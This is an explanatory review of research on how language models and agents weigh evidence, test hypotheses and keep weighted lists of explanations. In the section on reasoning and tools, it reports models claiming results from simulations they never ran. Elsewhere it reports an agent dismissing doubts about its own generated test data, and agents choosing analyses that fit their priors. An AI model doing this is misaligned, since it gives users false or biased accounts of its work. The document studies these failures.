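How much a belief should change depends on how much evidence it is already based on. An observer who starts with no preference about a coin and sees k heads in n tosses should predict heads on the next toss with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give 50%. After one more head, the first prediction rises to 60% and the second only to 51%.

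In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models preserve this difference. They define a belief's *content* as the current prediction and its *weight* as the number of new observations it is worth. They gave nine models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, either a full record of tosses or a summary of the counts, then added new tosses and measured how far the prediction moved. An ideal observer would give 64 tosses a weight of 64 in either form. The models' weights ranged from 20 to 53 with the full record and from 9 to 151 with the summary, and the largest model came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

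Suppose half of the first 64 coin tosses are heads, and then 12 of the next 16 are. The predicted chance of heads should rise from 50% to 55%. If a model gives the first 64 tosses the weight of only 9, its prediction would rise to 65%. If it gives them the weight of 151, its prediction would rise only to 52%. Models can update too much or too little on the same evidence, depending on the model and how the evidence is written.

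Li and colleagues conclude that models keep an answer without the evidence behind it and re-estimate its weight from the text each time. When a reasoning step first wrote out the counts, the models treated the 64 tosses as worth 58 to 67 tosses in either form. But they used the written count even when it was wrong. An agent that summarises its notes as "probably a simulation" loses the information it needs to decide how much a new observation should change its conclusion.

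Confidence also affects how strongly irrelevant information moves a belief. In an *anchoring* experiment, people or models see an arbitrary number before they estimate something. In *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, Owusu and Feldman (2026) told six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that a slot machine had stopped on 64 or 79, then asked how old Gandhi was when he died. The slot machine's number has nothing to do with Gandhi's age, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate should not move.

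Across 50 such questions, the anchor number shifted a model's probabilities less when the model had been more confident beforehand. The model's earlier accuracy made no detectable difference, so confident models resisted the anchor just as well when they were wrong. Part of the link with confidence is arithmetic, because halving the odds of the leading answer lowers its probability from 50% to 33%, but from 95% only to about 90%. This link was more consistent in models that had gone through further training after learning to continue text.

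High numbers affected the estimates more than low ones did. In the models trained to follow instructions, low numbers moved the estimate in the expected direction only 50–64% of the time, so some of their effect may be general disturbance rather than anchoring.

### A model's own answer and somebody else's

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, found that models are less likely to change an answer when they can see it. Seeing the answer gives a model no new evidence, because the model has already used whatever led to it. The researchers asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then presented advice that supposedly came from another model with a stated accuracy. The first answer was either visible or replaced with "xx". Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when the answer was visible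 and 32.5% when it was hidden.

Some changes in the hidden condition came from random token sampling, so part of the difference may be useful consistency. But showing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it, and the evidence did not justify that increase.

The researchers compared the effect of the advice with Bayes' rule. If a model is 75% sure of its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, the odds that its answer is right should fall from 3 to about 1.3 (3 × 0.3/0.7). The model should then be 56% sure and keep its answer. If the adviser agrees, the odds should rise to 7, or 88%. Compared with this standard, models gave far more weight to advice that contradicted them than to advice that supported them.

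This helps explain how a model can look both stubborn and easily swayed. Seeing its own answer makes it too confident, and an outside objection then moves it too far. The advice in these experiments came with a stated accuracy. A user who merely insists gives the model no new evidence, but this can also change its answers.

### Order and length

The order of two questions can change how biased a model appears. In *DERELAB*, the model normally judged the conclusion first and the effect of the new fact second. Reversing the order lowered Gemma-4-31B's accuracy in recognising that overturning facts weaken the conclusion from 97.0% to 26.4%. With thinking mode off, Qwen3-32B's confirmation gap rose from 67 to 82 points, and a Gemma model that had shown no gap on rules with exceptions developed a 26-point gap. Deciding whether the conclusion still holds seems to make a model work through the rules,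 which helps it judge the fact.

Models can also update their beliefs less as an interaction gets longer. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* used probes to track models' beliefs about an opponent's type in repeated games. In Llama 3.1 70B, the slope between the observed belief changes and those justified by the evidence began near 1 and later fell below it. The correlation between them dropped to less than half its initial value by round 10, and by the third turn in two games that were more complex. The prompts were still short at that point, so a full context window was not the cause. The model may be tracking the average of the opponent's moves, which changes less with each new move, instead of adding up the evidence from each one, as it should.

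The opponent's first and most recent moves were also the easiest to recover from Llama's activations, and those in the middle were the hardest. Evidence of equal strength may therefore change a model's belief less if it arrives in the middle of a long interaction.

### Reasoning and tools

Reasoning before answering removes much of the error in some tests. Thinking mode reduced Qwen3-32B's confirmation gap on rules with exceptions from 67 points to 1, and a short chain of thought made models better at keeping an answer after a withdrawal. But GPT-5-mini also reasons before it answers, and its gap on the same rules was 67 points. The positive martingale scores also came from chains of thought.

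Reasoning helps most when the model can calculate the answer. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gave models eight fictional classes of protein and a prior over them. The prompt also stated how the hidden attributes of each class were distributed and how experimental results depended on those attributes, from which the models had to work out how probable each result was under each class. After up to six experiments, they reported how probable each class was. Without reasoning, all five models ended with at least 30 percentage points less probability on the right class than a program that applied Bayes' rule and chose its own experiments. With reasoning, the newer models calculated nearly exact posteriors, and Gemma-4-31B matched the program.

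In a harder version, the posterior has no exact formula and requires a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but gave inaccurate posteriors when it couldn't run code. Models that couldn't run code sometimes reported results from simulations they had never run. When Gemini could run Python, it wrote a working simulation, and its posteriors again matched the program's.

A tool helps less when the model only consults it. Some agents in the biochemistry study could call a statistical model that estimated each option's value and uncertainty, but access to it did not reliably improve their results. They still stayed close to the options already listed in their prompt.

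In the protein task, Filbry and colleagues gave the models everything they needed to derive the likelihoods, by formula in the simple version and by simulation in the harder one. In a game of twenty questions, the researchers used the models' own likelihoods, and Gemma-4-31B with reasoning stayed mostly consistent with them for up to ten questions. This does not show that the likelihoods were right. An agent deciding whether a server is real has to estimate the likelihoods itself, so it can calculate perfectly and still reach a wrong conclusion if its estimates are bad.

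## Which evidence models look for

An agent that only runs tests its favourite hypothesis would pass can stay wrong even if it updates correctly on every result. This matters because agents choose much of their own evidence when they decide what to search for, which file to open or which analysis to run.

### The three-number task

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 fit a rule he had in mind. They had to find the rule by proposing other triples, and he told them whether each one fit. Many thought of a rule like "numbers rising by two" and proposed triples such as 8-10-12. These always fit, because the actual rule was "any rising numbers".

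Suppose the rules "rising by two" and "any rising numbers" are equally likely. Both predict a yes for 8-10-12, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay even no matter how many triples like it someone tries. The triple 1-2-3 separates the rules because only "any rising numbers" predicts a yes.

*Expected information gain* measures this difference before anyone runs the test. It is the present uncertainty minus the average uncertainty afterwards:

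gain = H(now) − Σ P(result) × H(after that result)

The sum runs over the possible results, and H = −Σ p log₂ p is the uncertainty in bits, summed over the hypotheses. Two equally likely rules give H = 1. Testing 8-10-12 leaves H at 1, so the gain is zero. Testing 1-2-3 reduces H to 0 whatever the answer, so the gain is one bit. In 1956, the statistician Dennis Lindley published a measure of the information an experiment provides, and work on question-asking agents, such as *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025), still cites it.

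The expected gain also depends on how much probability the agent gives the alternative, "any rising numbers". If it is 95% sure of "rising by two", the expected gain from 1-2-3 falls to 0.29 bits. If "rising by two" is its only hypothesis, every test has an expected gain of zero.

### When a confirming test can refute a hypothesis

Psychologists often call the preference for triples like 8-10-12 confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha (1987) argue in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* that much of it is a *positive test strategy*, or checking cases where the hypothesis predicts a yes. This strategy often works well, but that depends on how the hypothesis relates to the true rule. The table shows what can refute "rising by two" under three true rules.

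| True rule | Triples that rise by two | Other triples |
|---|---|---|
| Any rising numbers | Always yes, so they cannot refute it | 2-4-7 gets a yes and refutes it |
| Consecutive even numbers | 1-3-5 gets a no and refutes it | Always no, so they cannot refute it |
| Three even numbers | 1-3-5 gets a no and refutes it | 4-6-2 gets a yes and refutes it |

Wason deliberately chose the first case, where the hypothesis is too narrow and positive tests are useless. Someone who doesn't know the rule can't tell which case they are in, so running a high share of positive tests is not always a mistake.

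### How models do on the task

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a version of the task to eleven models, counting a model with and without thinking mode as two. The opening triple always fit four possible rules. Each model then alternated between stating a guess and testing a triple, for up to 45 rounds.

All eleven models mostly tested triples that fit their current guess, which made up between 58% and 88% of their tests. In one example, the opening triple was (12, −36, −36) and the rule was that all three numbers are even. The model guessed that the second and third numbers had to be equal. It tested (2, 4, 4) and (4, 6, 6), was told that both fit the rule, and kept its guess.

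The models found the rule in 6% to 73% of games, and those that ran more disconfirming tests tended to do better. Some of this link may exist because failure changes the mix of tests counted. A stuck model may keep repeating similar tests, and all tests in a failed game count, while in a solved game only those before the first correct guess do. Thinking mode also improved results without making models run more disconfirming tests. Qwen3-32B found 33% of the rules without thinking mode and 41% with it, while its share of confirming tests rose from about two thirds to 88%.

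Some of the hidden rules were also narrow, such as "all cube numbers", so a positive test could have refuted a broader guess. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) uses games designed to encourage guesses that are too narrow. The games use words instead of numbers, and the opening examples come from a small part of the correct category. A model might see a pocketed bat, a skimmer and a tarsier when the answer is "animals". If it guesses "vertebrates", it has to test an invertebrate such as a beetle to discover its mistake.

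GPT-5.2-Chat used positive tests only 27% of the time and solved 75% of these games. Models without reasoning training used positive tests 66–82% of the time, and the best of them solved 41%. GPT-5-Nano, one of the smallest models, had reasoning training but solved only 12%.

### Teaching models to consider counterexamples

Jhaveri and colleagues tried two prompts based on experiments with people. *Think-in-Opposites* is an instruction to pick a feature of the last triple and test a triple that is opposite in that respect. *Dual-Goal* uses the label DAX for triples that fit the rule and MED for all others, and the model's task is to find the rule for each label.

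Klayman and Ha describe an earlier experiment in which people did much better with the DAX and MED labels. The participants ran even fewer negative tests than usual, but they treated DAX and MED as separate hypotheses and tested each with examples that should fit it. An example meant to confirm the MED rule can refute the DAX rule, so a preference for confirming tests does less harm when someone is testing two opposing hypotheses.

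With thinking mode on, the two prompts raised the average share of rules that models found from 42% to 56%. With it off, Think-in-Opposites raised the share by about 6 percentage points, while Dual-Goal lowered it by about 6.

Jhaveri and colleagues then trained Qwen3 models on tests they had proposed under the Think-in-Opposites instruction, but left the instruction out of the training prompts. On new number rules, the trained models did about as well without the instruction as the original models did with it.

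The training also helped on the Blicket test, in which a model places objects on a machine to learn which ones turn it on and by what rule. Using the prompt directly on that task helped more, raising Qwen3-32B's success rate with thinking from 57% to 86%.

The last test was mathematics, where models had up to five more attempts after being told that an answer was wrong. On AIME 2025, the trained 8-billion-parameter model eventually solved 60% of the problems, compared with 33% for the original. On a harder set, it solved 40%, and the original solved 30%. The 32-billion-parameter model's gains were too small to distinguish from chance. The smaller model had also written about 1,700 tokens per turn under Think-in-Opposites, up from 1,100, so the training may have taught it to reason for longer as well as to look for counterexamples.

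### Choosing questions that split the hypotheses

Another approach is to calculate the expected information gain of several experiments and run the one with the highest. The system by Piriyakulkij and colleagues keeps a list of possible rules, each written as a sentence and a short program. A language model suggests experiments, each rule's program predicts their results, and the system uses these predictions to choose which experiment to run.

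They compared the system with people playing Zendo, a game in which players build arrangements of coloured shapes and learn whether each belongs to a hidden category. After seven experiments, people judged eight new arrangements and were more accurate on those outside the category than on those inside it. The system made the same pattern of errors, while a language model on its own did not. The system also predicted people's answers better than a Bayesian program designed for that dataset. Beyond a certain point, giving the system more computation made it less like people, so the version that best matches people is not necessarily the one that finds the right rule most often.

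In a shopping test, the system asked questions to work out which product a customer wanted. Its questions were more informative than those of ordinary prompted models, and it was more likely to find the product. But the list of products was fixed in advance. In an open-ended investigation, the right explanation may be missing from the list, and the system would then choose questions that distinguish between wrong explanations.

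More informative questions seem to make guessing games shorter. In 858 games, *GuessingGame* (2025) found that a one-standard-deviation increase in information gain per question was associated with a 43% reduction in expected game length. *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (2026) measured the information gain from yes-or-no questions and found that larger models asked better questions, especially with a chain of thought. Smaller models partly closed the gap by considering more questions at each turn.

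### What agents search for

A user's hypothesis can change what an agent finds. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave agents questions about fictional people and events, with a small collection of documents to search. In some runs the user suggested a wrong answer, said they were unsure and asked the agent to check. The table shows, in percentage points, how much this lowered both accuracy and the share of runs in which the agent found or opened a document supporting the correct answer.

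| Model | Accuracy | Found contrary evidence | Opened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −43.5 | −55.5 | −55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −42.0 | −41.0 | −42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | −34.0 | −9.5 | −32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −21.5 | −0.5 | −7.0 |
| GLM-5 | −21.2 | 0.0 | −1.5 |

When given a wrong suggestion, the GPT-5.6 models often failed to find the contrary evidence, while Qwen3-Next usually found it but opened it less often than without the suggestion. GLM-5 opened it almost as often as without the suggestion but still gave more wrong answers, so its problem was how it used the evidence. The suggestion had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5.

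The search tool matched keywords, so an agent that included the suggested name in its query would mostly get documents about that person. The GPT-5.6 results may therefore reflect a tendency to copy the user's words as much as a preference for confirming evidence.

Telling agents to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis raised accuracy by 23 points for Qwen3-Next and 30 points for GLM-5. The same instruction raised the share of runs in which MiniMax M2.5 opened contrary evidence by 7 points, but lowered its accuracy by 10.5 points.

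Earlier steps can also keep an agent searching in the wrong place. In another experiment, Xiao and Yu gave agents a record of ten earlier steps and measured how often they switched to a productive line of search. Qwen3-Next switched in 87% of runs after ten irrelevant steps, but in only 23.5% after ten steps towards a dead end. The difference was 4 to 17 percentage points for seven other models, and MiniMax M2.5 showed none. Telling the agents that someone else had taken the steps had no detectable effect.

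Agents that create their own test data have even more control over the result. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro that declared a hypothesis refuted because no model exceeded 85% accuracy on data the agent had generated, even though an earlier version of that data had produced 100% accuracy. The agent called it plausible that its data was harder than real data, but then dismissed this possibility with arguments that did not address the problem.

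A hypothesis may pass an agent's tests because it is right or because the tests were too weak. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) leaves both explanations open for an agent that recorded its belief in each hypothesis before and after testing.

### The same numbers under different labels

Even with a fixed dataset, an agent has to choose how to analyse it. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave four agents artificial datasets with identical numbers and changed only what the numbers described. In one task, the agents assessed whether an exposure causes throat cancer, and the exposure was COVID-19 vaccination, an unnamed "exposure X" or alcohol use. In the others, they assessed whether somebody had manipulated an election in the United States, an unnamed country or Venezuela, and whether one state would succeed in attacking another.

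Before the experiment, Yang repeatedly asked the agents which of two claims was more likely. All four ranked alcohol as the most likely cause of cancer and vaccination as the least likely.

In the medical data, the exposure was harmful, with an odds ratio of about 1.8 to 1.9. Agents could find this harm by adjusting for differences that existed between people before the exposure. If they also adjusted for medical visits and medication recorded afterwards, the estimated harm shrank or disappeared. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2 concluded that the exposure was harmful 70 to 88 percentage points more often when it was labelled alcohol than when it was labelled vaccination.

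Yang considers the evidence for such framing effects strong. The agents were given identical numbers but reached different conclusions in all three subjects, and the differences generally followed the beliefs they had stated beforehand. But this alone does not show biased reasoning, which Yang calls motivated reasoning, because two careful analysts with different priors can also reach different conclusions from the same data.

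To look for bias, Yang examined what the agents did after they ran the correct analysis. Claude ran another 4.5 commands on average with the vaccination label and 1.1 with the alcohol label. It might have had a legitimate reason to analyse vaccines differently, such as a belief that later medical visits played a different role. Yang therefore made a second dataset in which the exposure was harmless and the same misleading adjustment created a false harm. The table shows how often each agent based its final answer on that adjustment.

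| Agent | Real harm: alcohol | Real harm: vaccine | No harm: alcohol | No harm: vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini and GLM used the adjustment more for whichever label made the adjusted result agree with their prior. If the agents had instead chosen it because of a fixed belief about vaccines, they should have preferred it for vaccines in both datasets.

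Yang calls this evidence only suggestive. The reversal did not appear in every agent or every measure, and signs of biased reasoning were weaker in the election and military tasks. The number of extra commands is also ambiguous, because a careful analyst would also check a surprising result more thoroughly, though choosing an analysis because of its result is harder to defend.

Using a prior is not necessarily a flaw, but a user who asks what a dataset shows may not know that the answer also depends on the agent's prior. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most consistent agent, and it often applied a fixed analytical rule regardless of the intermediate results. Clearer instructions also helped GLM-5.2. Under the vaccination label, it found the real harm 12% of the time with the original instructions, 28% when the task specified the total effect of the exposure, and 46% when the task also identified which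 measurements came after the exposure. Under the alcohol label, it found the harm every time.

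## Keeping an explicit list of weighted hypotheses

An agent's conclusion usually mixes what it believed beforehand with what it found, and a reader can't easily separate the two. A *weighted hypothesis set* is an explicit list of hypotheses, each with a probability that the agent revises after every observation. The list shows which explanations the agent considered, how probable it thought each one was at the start, and which observations changed those estimates.

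The standard way to maintain a list of weighted hypotheses is *sequential Monte Carlo*. Statisticians use it to track things they can't observe directly, such as the position of a moving robot.

### The loop

With a language model, the procedure works like this:

1. The model writes several hypotheses in words, and each gets a starting weight.
2. When an observation arrives, the model estimates how likely it would be under each hypothesis. The program multiplies each weight by that likelihood.
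3. The program divides the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. If a few hypotheses hold nearly all the weight, the program *resamples*. It draws a new list of the same length from the old one, at random and in proportion to the weights. This usually copies the probable hypotheses and drops the improbable ones.
5. The model rewrites the copies or adds fresh hypotheses, so that the list doesn't fill up with duplicates.

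Suppose an agent is investigating why a website has become slow. It first finds that only pages with stored images are slow, and then finds read errors in the system log.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of slow images | New weight | Likelihood of read errors | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too many visitors | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Faulty update | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
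| Failing disk | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.67 |

For the disk, the first step gives 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The three products add up to 0.30, so the disk's new weight is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30. After the second observation, it has the largest weight.

If the agent had kept only the two most probable hypotheses at the start, it would have dropped the disk hypothesis. It would then give the faulty update, which is the wrong answer, a probability of 83%. That is higher than the probability it gives the right answer when it keeps the full list.

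The sum in step 3, which is the probability that the whole list assigned to the observation, gives some warning of this. For the read errors, it is 0.36 with the disk on the list and 0.17 without it. A low sum does not prove that a hypothesis is missing, because a detailed observation can be improbable under every hypothesis, including the true one.

*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) uses a similar total to detect when the current hypotheses about the environment explain an observation too poorly. The program then draws new ones, runs them through the actions recorded so far and favours those that fit the whole history. An agent that thinks of the failing disk only after the second observation should likewise score that hypothesis on both observations. If it starts that hypothesis at a weight of 0.1 and scores it only on future evidence, it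 ignores two observations that should have raised the weight to 0.67.

### Effective sample size

The usual measure of how concentrated the weights are is the *effective sample size*:

ESS = 1 / Σ w²

It equals the number of hypotheses when all the weights are equal, and 1 when one hypothesis has all the weight. In the website example it starts at 2.2, rises to 2.6 after the first observation and falls to 1.9 after the second.

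*Verbalized Particle Posterior* (Zhang, Lian and Li, 2026) resamples when the effective sample size falls below half the length of the list, which would be 1.5 here. A third observation with the same likelihoods as the second would give weights of 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90 and an effective sample size of 1.2, so the program would resample. The faulty update would still have a 9% probability, but three independent draws would miss it about 75% of the time.

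Resampling directs the remaining effort to the probable hypotheses. For example, three copies of "failing disk" can become a worn-out disk, a loose cable and a faulty controller. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) uses resampling for the same purpose, but on unfinished passages of text instead of hypotheses.

An agent can also set a hypothesis aside without deleting it. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, the agent can mark a hypothesis as supported only at a probability of 0.8 or more and as refuted only at 0.2 or less. If the agent can't test a hypothesis any further, it marks the hypothesis as dormant and gives a reason, and the full record remains available. Several hypotheses can be true together, and the agent can merge them, so their probabilities don't have to add up to 1.

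### Learning rules and tracking beliefs

Zhang, Lian and Li applied the loop to rules that a model learns from labelled examples. In one task, the label of a sequence of four integers depends on whether the sum of its digits is even. A list of ten weighted rules reached 100% accuracy in all three runs, while a single rule that the model kept revising averaged 87.2%. When five such rules voted with equal weight, accuracy averaged 67.2%, even though at least one of the five was 100% accurate in every run.

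*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar loop, called *thought tracing*, to work out what a person in a story believes. The model splits the story into events and notes what the person saw of each. It then writes four hypotheses about the person's beliefs. If David opens a cabinet, for example, one hypothesis may be that he thinks the object he wants is inside. The model rates how likely the action would be under each hypothesis, using six options from "very likely" to "very unlikely", and the program turns the ratings into weights. A weighted summary of the hypotheses then goes beside each event in the story, and the model answers questions about the expanded text.

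On a test about true and false beliefs, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 59.5% to 76.0%, compared with 67.0% for an ordinary chain of thought. But on questions about people searching a home, Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 47.0% to 44.0%, although it reached 58.0% when the model also wrote a chain of thought.

Thought tracing departs from Bayes' rule because it bases each new weight only on the latest action, without multiplying by the old weight. In the website example, the disk would get a weight of 0.73 after the read errors, whatever the agent had found before. Earlier events can still influence the result, since the model reads the story so far whenever it rewrites the hypotheses.

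### Ranked diagnoses

Doctors keep a ranked list of possible diagnoses, called a *differential diagnosis*. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built at Microsoft that does the same. They turned 304 difficult published cases into exercises that begin with a few sentences about the patient. The system must ask for everything else, and each test adds to the cost.

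One model plays five doctors. The first lists the three most likely diagnoses with their probabilities and updates the list after each finding. The second chooses tests that distinguish between the leading diagnoses, the third argues against the most likely one, the fourth looks for cheaper options, and the fifth checks the output. The table shows the results with OpenAI's o3.

| Setup | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
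|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Five roles, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Five roles with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

For o3, the clearest benefit of a single panel was lower cost, because its gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. Weaker models gained more accuracy. The physicians who tried a subset of the cases averaged 19.9% accuracy, but they were generalists who were not allowed to look anything up.

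In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. o3 alone settled on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. In its first round, the panel listed poisoning from something in the hospital as a possibility. It asked the patient about hand sanitiser and confirmed the diagnosis for $795. Nori and colleagues credit such differences to the ranked list and the doctor who argues against it. But the panel adds all five roles to o3 at once, so comparing it with o3 alone can't show how much the list contributes.

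### One probability with a summary of the evidence

Several agents from 2026 keep similar records, and their developers tested the parts separately. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) uses the simplest record. For a yes-or-no question about the future, the agent keeps one probability, a confidence level, the main evidence on each side and a list of open questions. The model rewrites this record after each search. The record doesn't include rival explanations of why the event might happen.

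Murphy tested the record on 400 past forecasting questions, on a scale where a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50% scores 50. The record raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 3.0 points and Gemini 3 Flash's by 2.0, with most of the gain coming from prediction-market questions. GPT-5.4's score fell by 0.4, which may be due to chance.

The recorded probability doesn't always change when the evidence arrives. One question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the agent kept its probability at 0.65 through seven steps of searching and lowered it to 0.28 only when it submitted its forecast. The drop came from combining two concerns about how the site updates its maps, which the agent had not done until then, and not from a new search result. The site did not make the change in time.

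### Separating facts from rival hypotheses

Liu (2026), in *Track, Rank, Crack*, introduces SLEUTH, a set of instructions for agents that answer questions through a series of searches. After each search, the agent writes out three lists:

- confirmed facts, each with its source
- candidate answers, ranked by confidence and linked to the facts for and against them
- open questions, the most important of which determines the next search

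Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the exact answer to 53.1% of questions that require four linked facts when it used SLEUTH, and to 42.0% when it ran as an ordinary agent with the same search tools.

The lists are useful only if the model keeps them up to date. GLM-5 received the same instructions but followed the format on only about 15% of turns, and scored 29.9% on these questions. With a clearer prompt and a program that rejected replies without the lists, it followed the format on about 99% of turns and scored 48.9%.

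*LAMB* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) stores facts and hypotheses as vectors instead of text. Suppose an agent looking for a laptop has ruled out the dresser, but the laptop may be on the bed, in a drawer or on a shelf. LAMB stores what the agent has established in a shared *Common* state and the alternatives in eight *Delta* states, each with a weight. After an action, it compares how well each Delta predicted the result and uses this to update the Deltas. A learned function then calculates the new weights, so they are not strictly Bayesian posteriors.

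A set of complete alternatives can represent how possibilities depend on each other, which separate probabilities can't. Suppose a mug is either in the cabinet or in the sink, with equal probability. An agent that stores 50% for each place and treats the two as independent assigns a 25% probability to the mug being in both places and 25% to its being in neither. Two equally weighted hypotheses, one for each place, assign zero probability to both of these impossible cases.

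LAMB runs on an 8-billion-parameter model that Ding and colleagues trained for each kind of task. It completed 92.5% of a set of household tasks within 30 actions, compared with 86.5% for PABU, an earlier method that summarises progress in words. Gemini 3 Flash, which had no special training and read its full history, completed 97.5%. On longer science experiments, LAMB reached 83.5% and Gemini 72.5%.

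### Where the list goes wrong

Reweighting can't add a hypothesis that the model never proposed, and several hypotheses from the same model may share the same error. Kim and colleagues found that when a person in a story kept seeing an object while searching, the models often proposed that the person wanted that object, even though someone who sees what they want would normally stop searching. Keeping only a short list adds to the risk of missing the correct answer when it looks improbable at first, as it often does in medical cases chosen for their difficulty. Microsoft's system can bring back a diagnosis that has fallen out of its top three, but the model has to propose it again.

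Misleading facts can also cause mistakes, because SLEUTH never withdraws a confirmed fact and each one keeps affecting the ranking of the answers.

**Unreliable likelihoods.** Murphy tested explicit Bayesian updating on 80 questions. A model rated from 0 to 10 how typical each search result would be if the event were going to happen, and separately how typical it would be if it were not. The program converted the two ratings into a likelihood ratio:

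ratio = (rating if yes + 0.5) / (rating if no + 0.5)

The best of eight versions scored 65.7. Letting the model simply rewrite its probability scored 70.4, and ignoring the searches altogether scored 63.1.

Even the best version worked only when Murphy weakened the evidence by raising each ratio to the power of 0.35. Ratings of 8 and 4 give a ratio of about 1.9, which this reduces to 1.25. In another version the best power was 0, which discards the evidence. Murphy chose these powers on the same 80 questions, which should have favoured the explicit method.

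The hard part is probably estimating the likelihoods rather than the arithmetic, since Filbry and colleagues found that models could calculate nearly exact posteriors when the prompt contained what they needed to work them out. Zhang, Lian and Li avoid this difficulty because their rules predict labels, so the program can score a rule by counting its errors. An agent that reads news articles or server logs cannot score its hypotheses this way.

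Suppose a list contains three paraphrases of "faulty update" and one entry for "failing disk", all with equal weight. The faulty update hypothesis starts at 75% only because the model described it three times. Counting the paraphrases as one hypothesis lowers the effective sample size from 4 to 1.6.

Thought tracing checks whether its hypotheses are too similar and paraphrases them if they are, but paraphrasing can change the wording without changing the idea. Ding and colleagues had the language model process each Delta alone and compared the ten most probable words it produced. On average, two Deltas shared only about three of the ten. The Deltas therefore contain different information, but they may not represent competing accounts of the situation.

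**One weight that swallows the rest.** In the method of Zhang, Lian and Li, a correct prediction has a likelihood of 0.95 and a wrong one 0.05, so each additional error divides a rule's weight by 19. A rule with three more errors than another over the same examples would get 6,859 times less weight. To keep more rules in play early on, they *temper* the weights:

weight ∝ exp(log likelihood / β)

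They lower β from 10 to 1 during training. At β = 10, three additional errors divide the weight by only 2.4.

Tempering also helps when observations are not independent, such as several pages on the same server, which is Murphy's reason for weakening the ratios. If the observations are independent, tempering makes the agent update too little.

Keeping several hypotheses takes more computation than keeping one. A list of ten rules took 15.8 times as long as revising one rule, and about three times as long as five separate runs. SLEUTH cost a third more than the ordinary agent on the four-fact questions, and without a prompt to stop searching and answer, it ran out of turns on 24.7% of them. LAMB adds only one vector to the model's input for each hypothesis, but its training needs facts about the hidden state of the environment, which are usually available only in a simulator. The extra computation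 hardly matters in medicine, where Nori and colleagues put the cost of running the model at about $0.15 per case.

### Several hypotheses or better records

These systems keep several hypotheses, but they also keep better records of the evidence. Some of the experiments separate the effects of the two by adding or removing one part at a time.

| System and test | Change | Effect in percentage points |
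|---|---|---|
| Thought tracing, GPT-4o on true and false beliefs | Leave out what the person saw | −16.2 |
| Thought tracing, same test | Give all hypotheses equal weight | −4.2 |
| SLEUTH, four-fact questions | Add confirmed facts to an ordinary agent | +7.9 |
| SLEUTH, same test | Add ranked hypotheses to the facts | −1.0 |
| SLEUTH, same test | Add ranked hypotheses and open questions to the facts | +3.2 |
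| LAMB, household tasks within 50 actions | Remove the Common state | −2.0 |
| LAMB, same test | Remove the Delta states | −5.0 |

In thought tracing and SLEUTH, most of the benefit came from the record of evidence. Across three models and three tests, leaving out what the person saw lowered thought tracing's scores by up to 20.8 points, while weighting the hypotheses equally lowered them by at most 9. Equal weighting still keeps four hypotheses on the list, so this comparison measures the value of weighting them, not of having several.

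Free-form notes did not help Liu's agent on the four-fact questions, so the structure of the record seems to matter. Ranked hypotheses helped only when combined with open questions, probably because the agent could then search for evidence that would decide between them. The 3.2-point gain amounts to only about 13 questions, but the full system also beat the facts alone on the other four question sets, two of which had more than 7,000 questions each.

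LAMB is the exception, since removing the alternatives hurt performance more than removing the shared facts. But the Deltas make up eight of the twelve vectors the model reads, so part of the loss may come from the smaller memory. Some of LAMB's advantage over PABU also seems to come from better record-keeping. On the household tasks, about 20% of PABU's actions retried a failed action without fixing the cause, and LAMB made no such retries.

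Murphy's agent had only one probability and no list of competing hypotheses, so its gains also came mainly from record-keeping. Better search queries may explain some of the gains.

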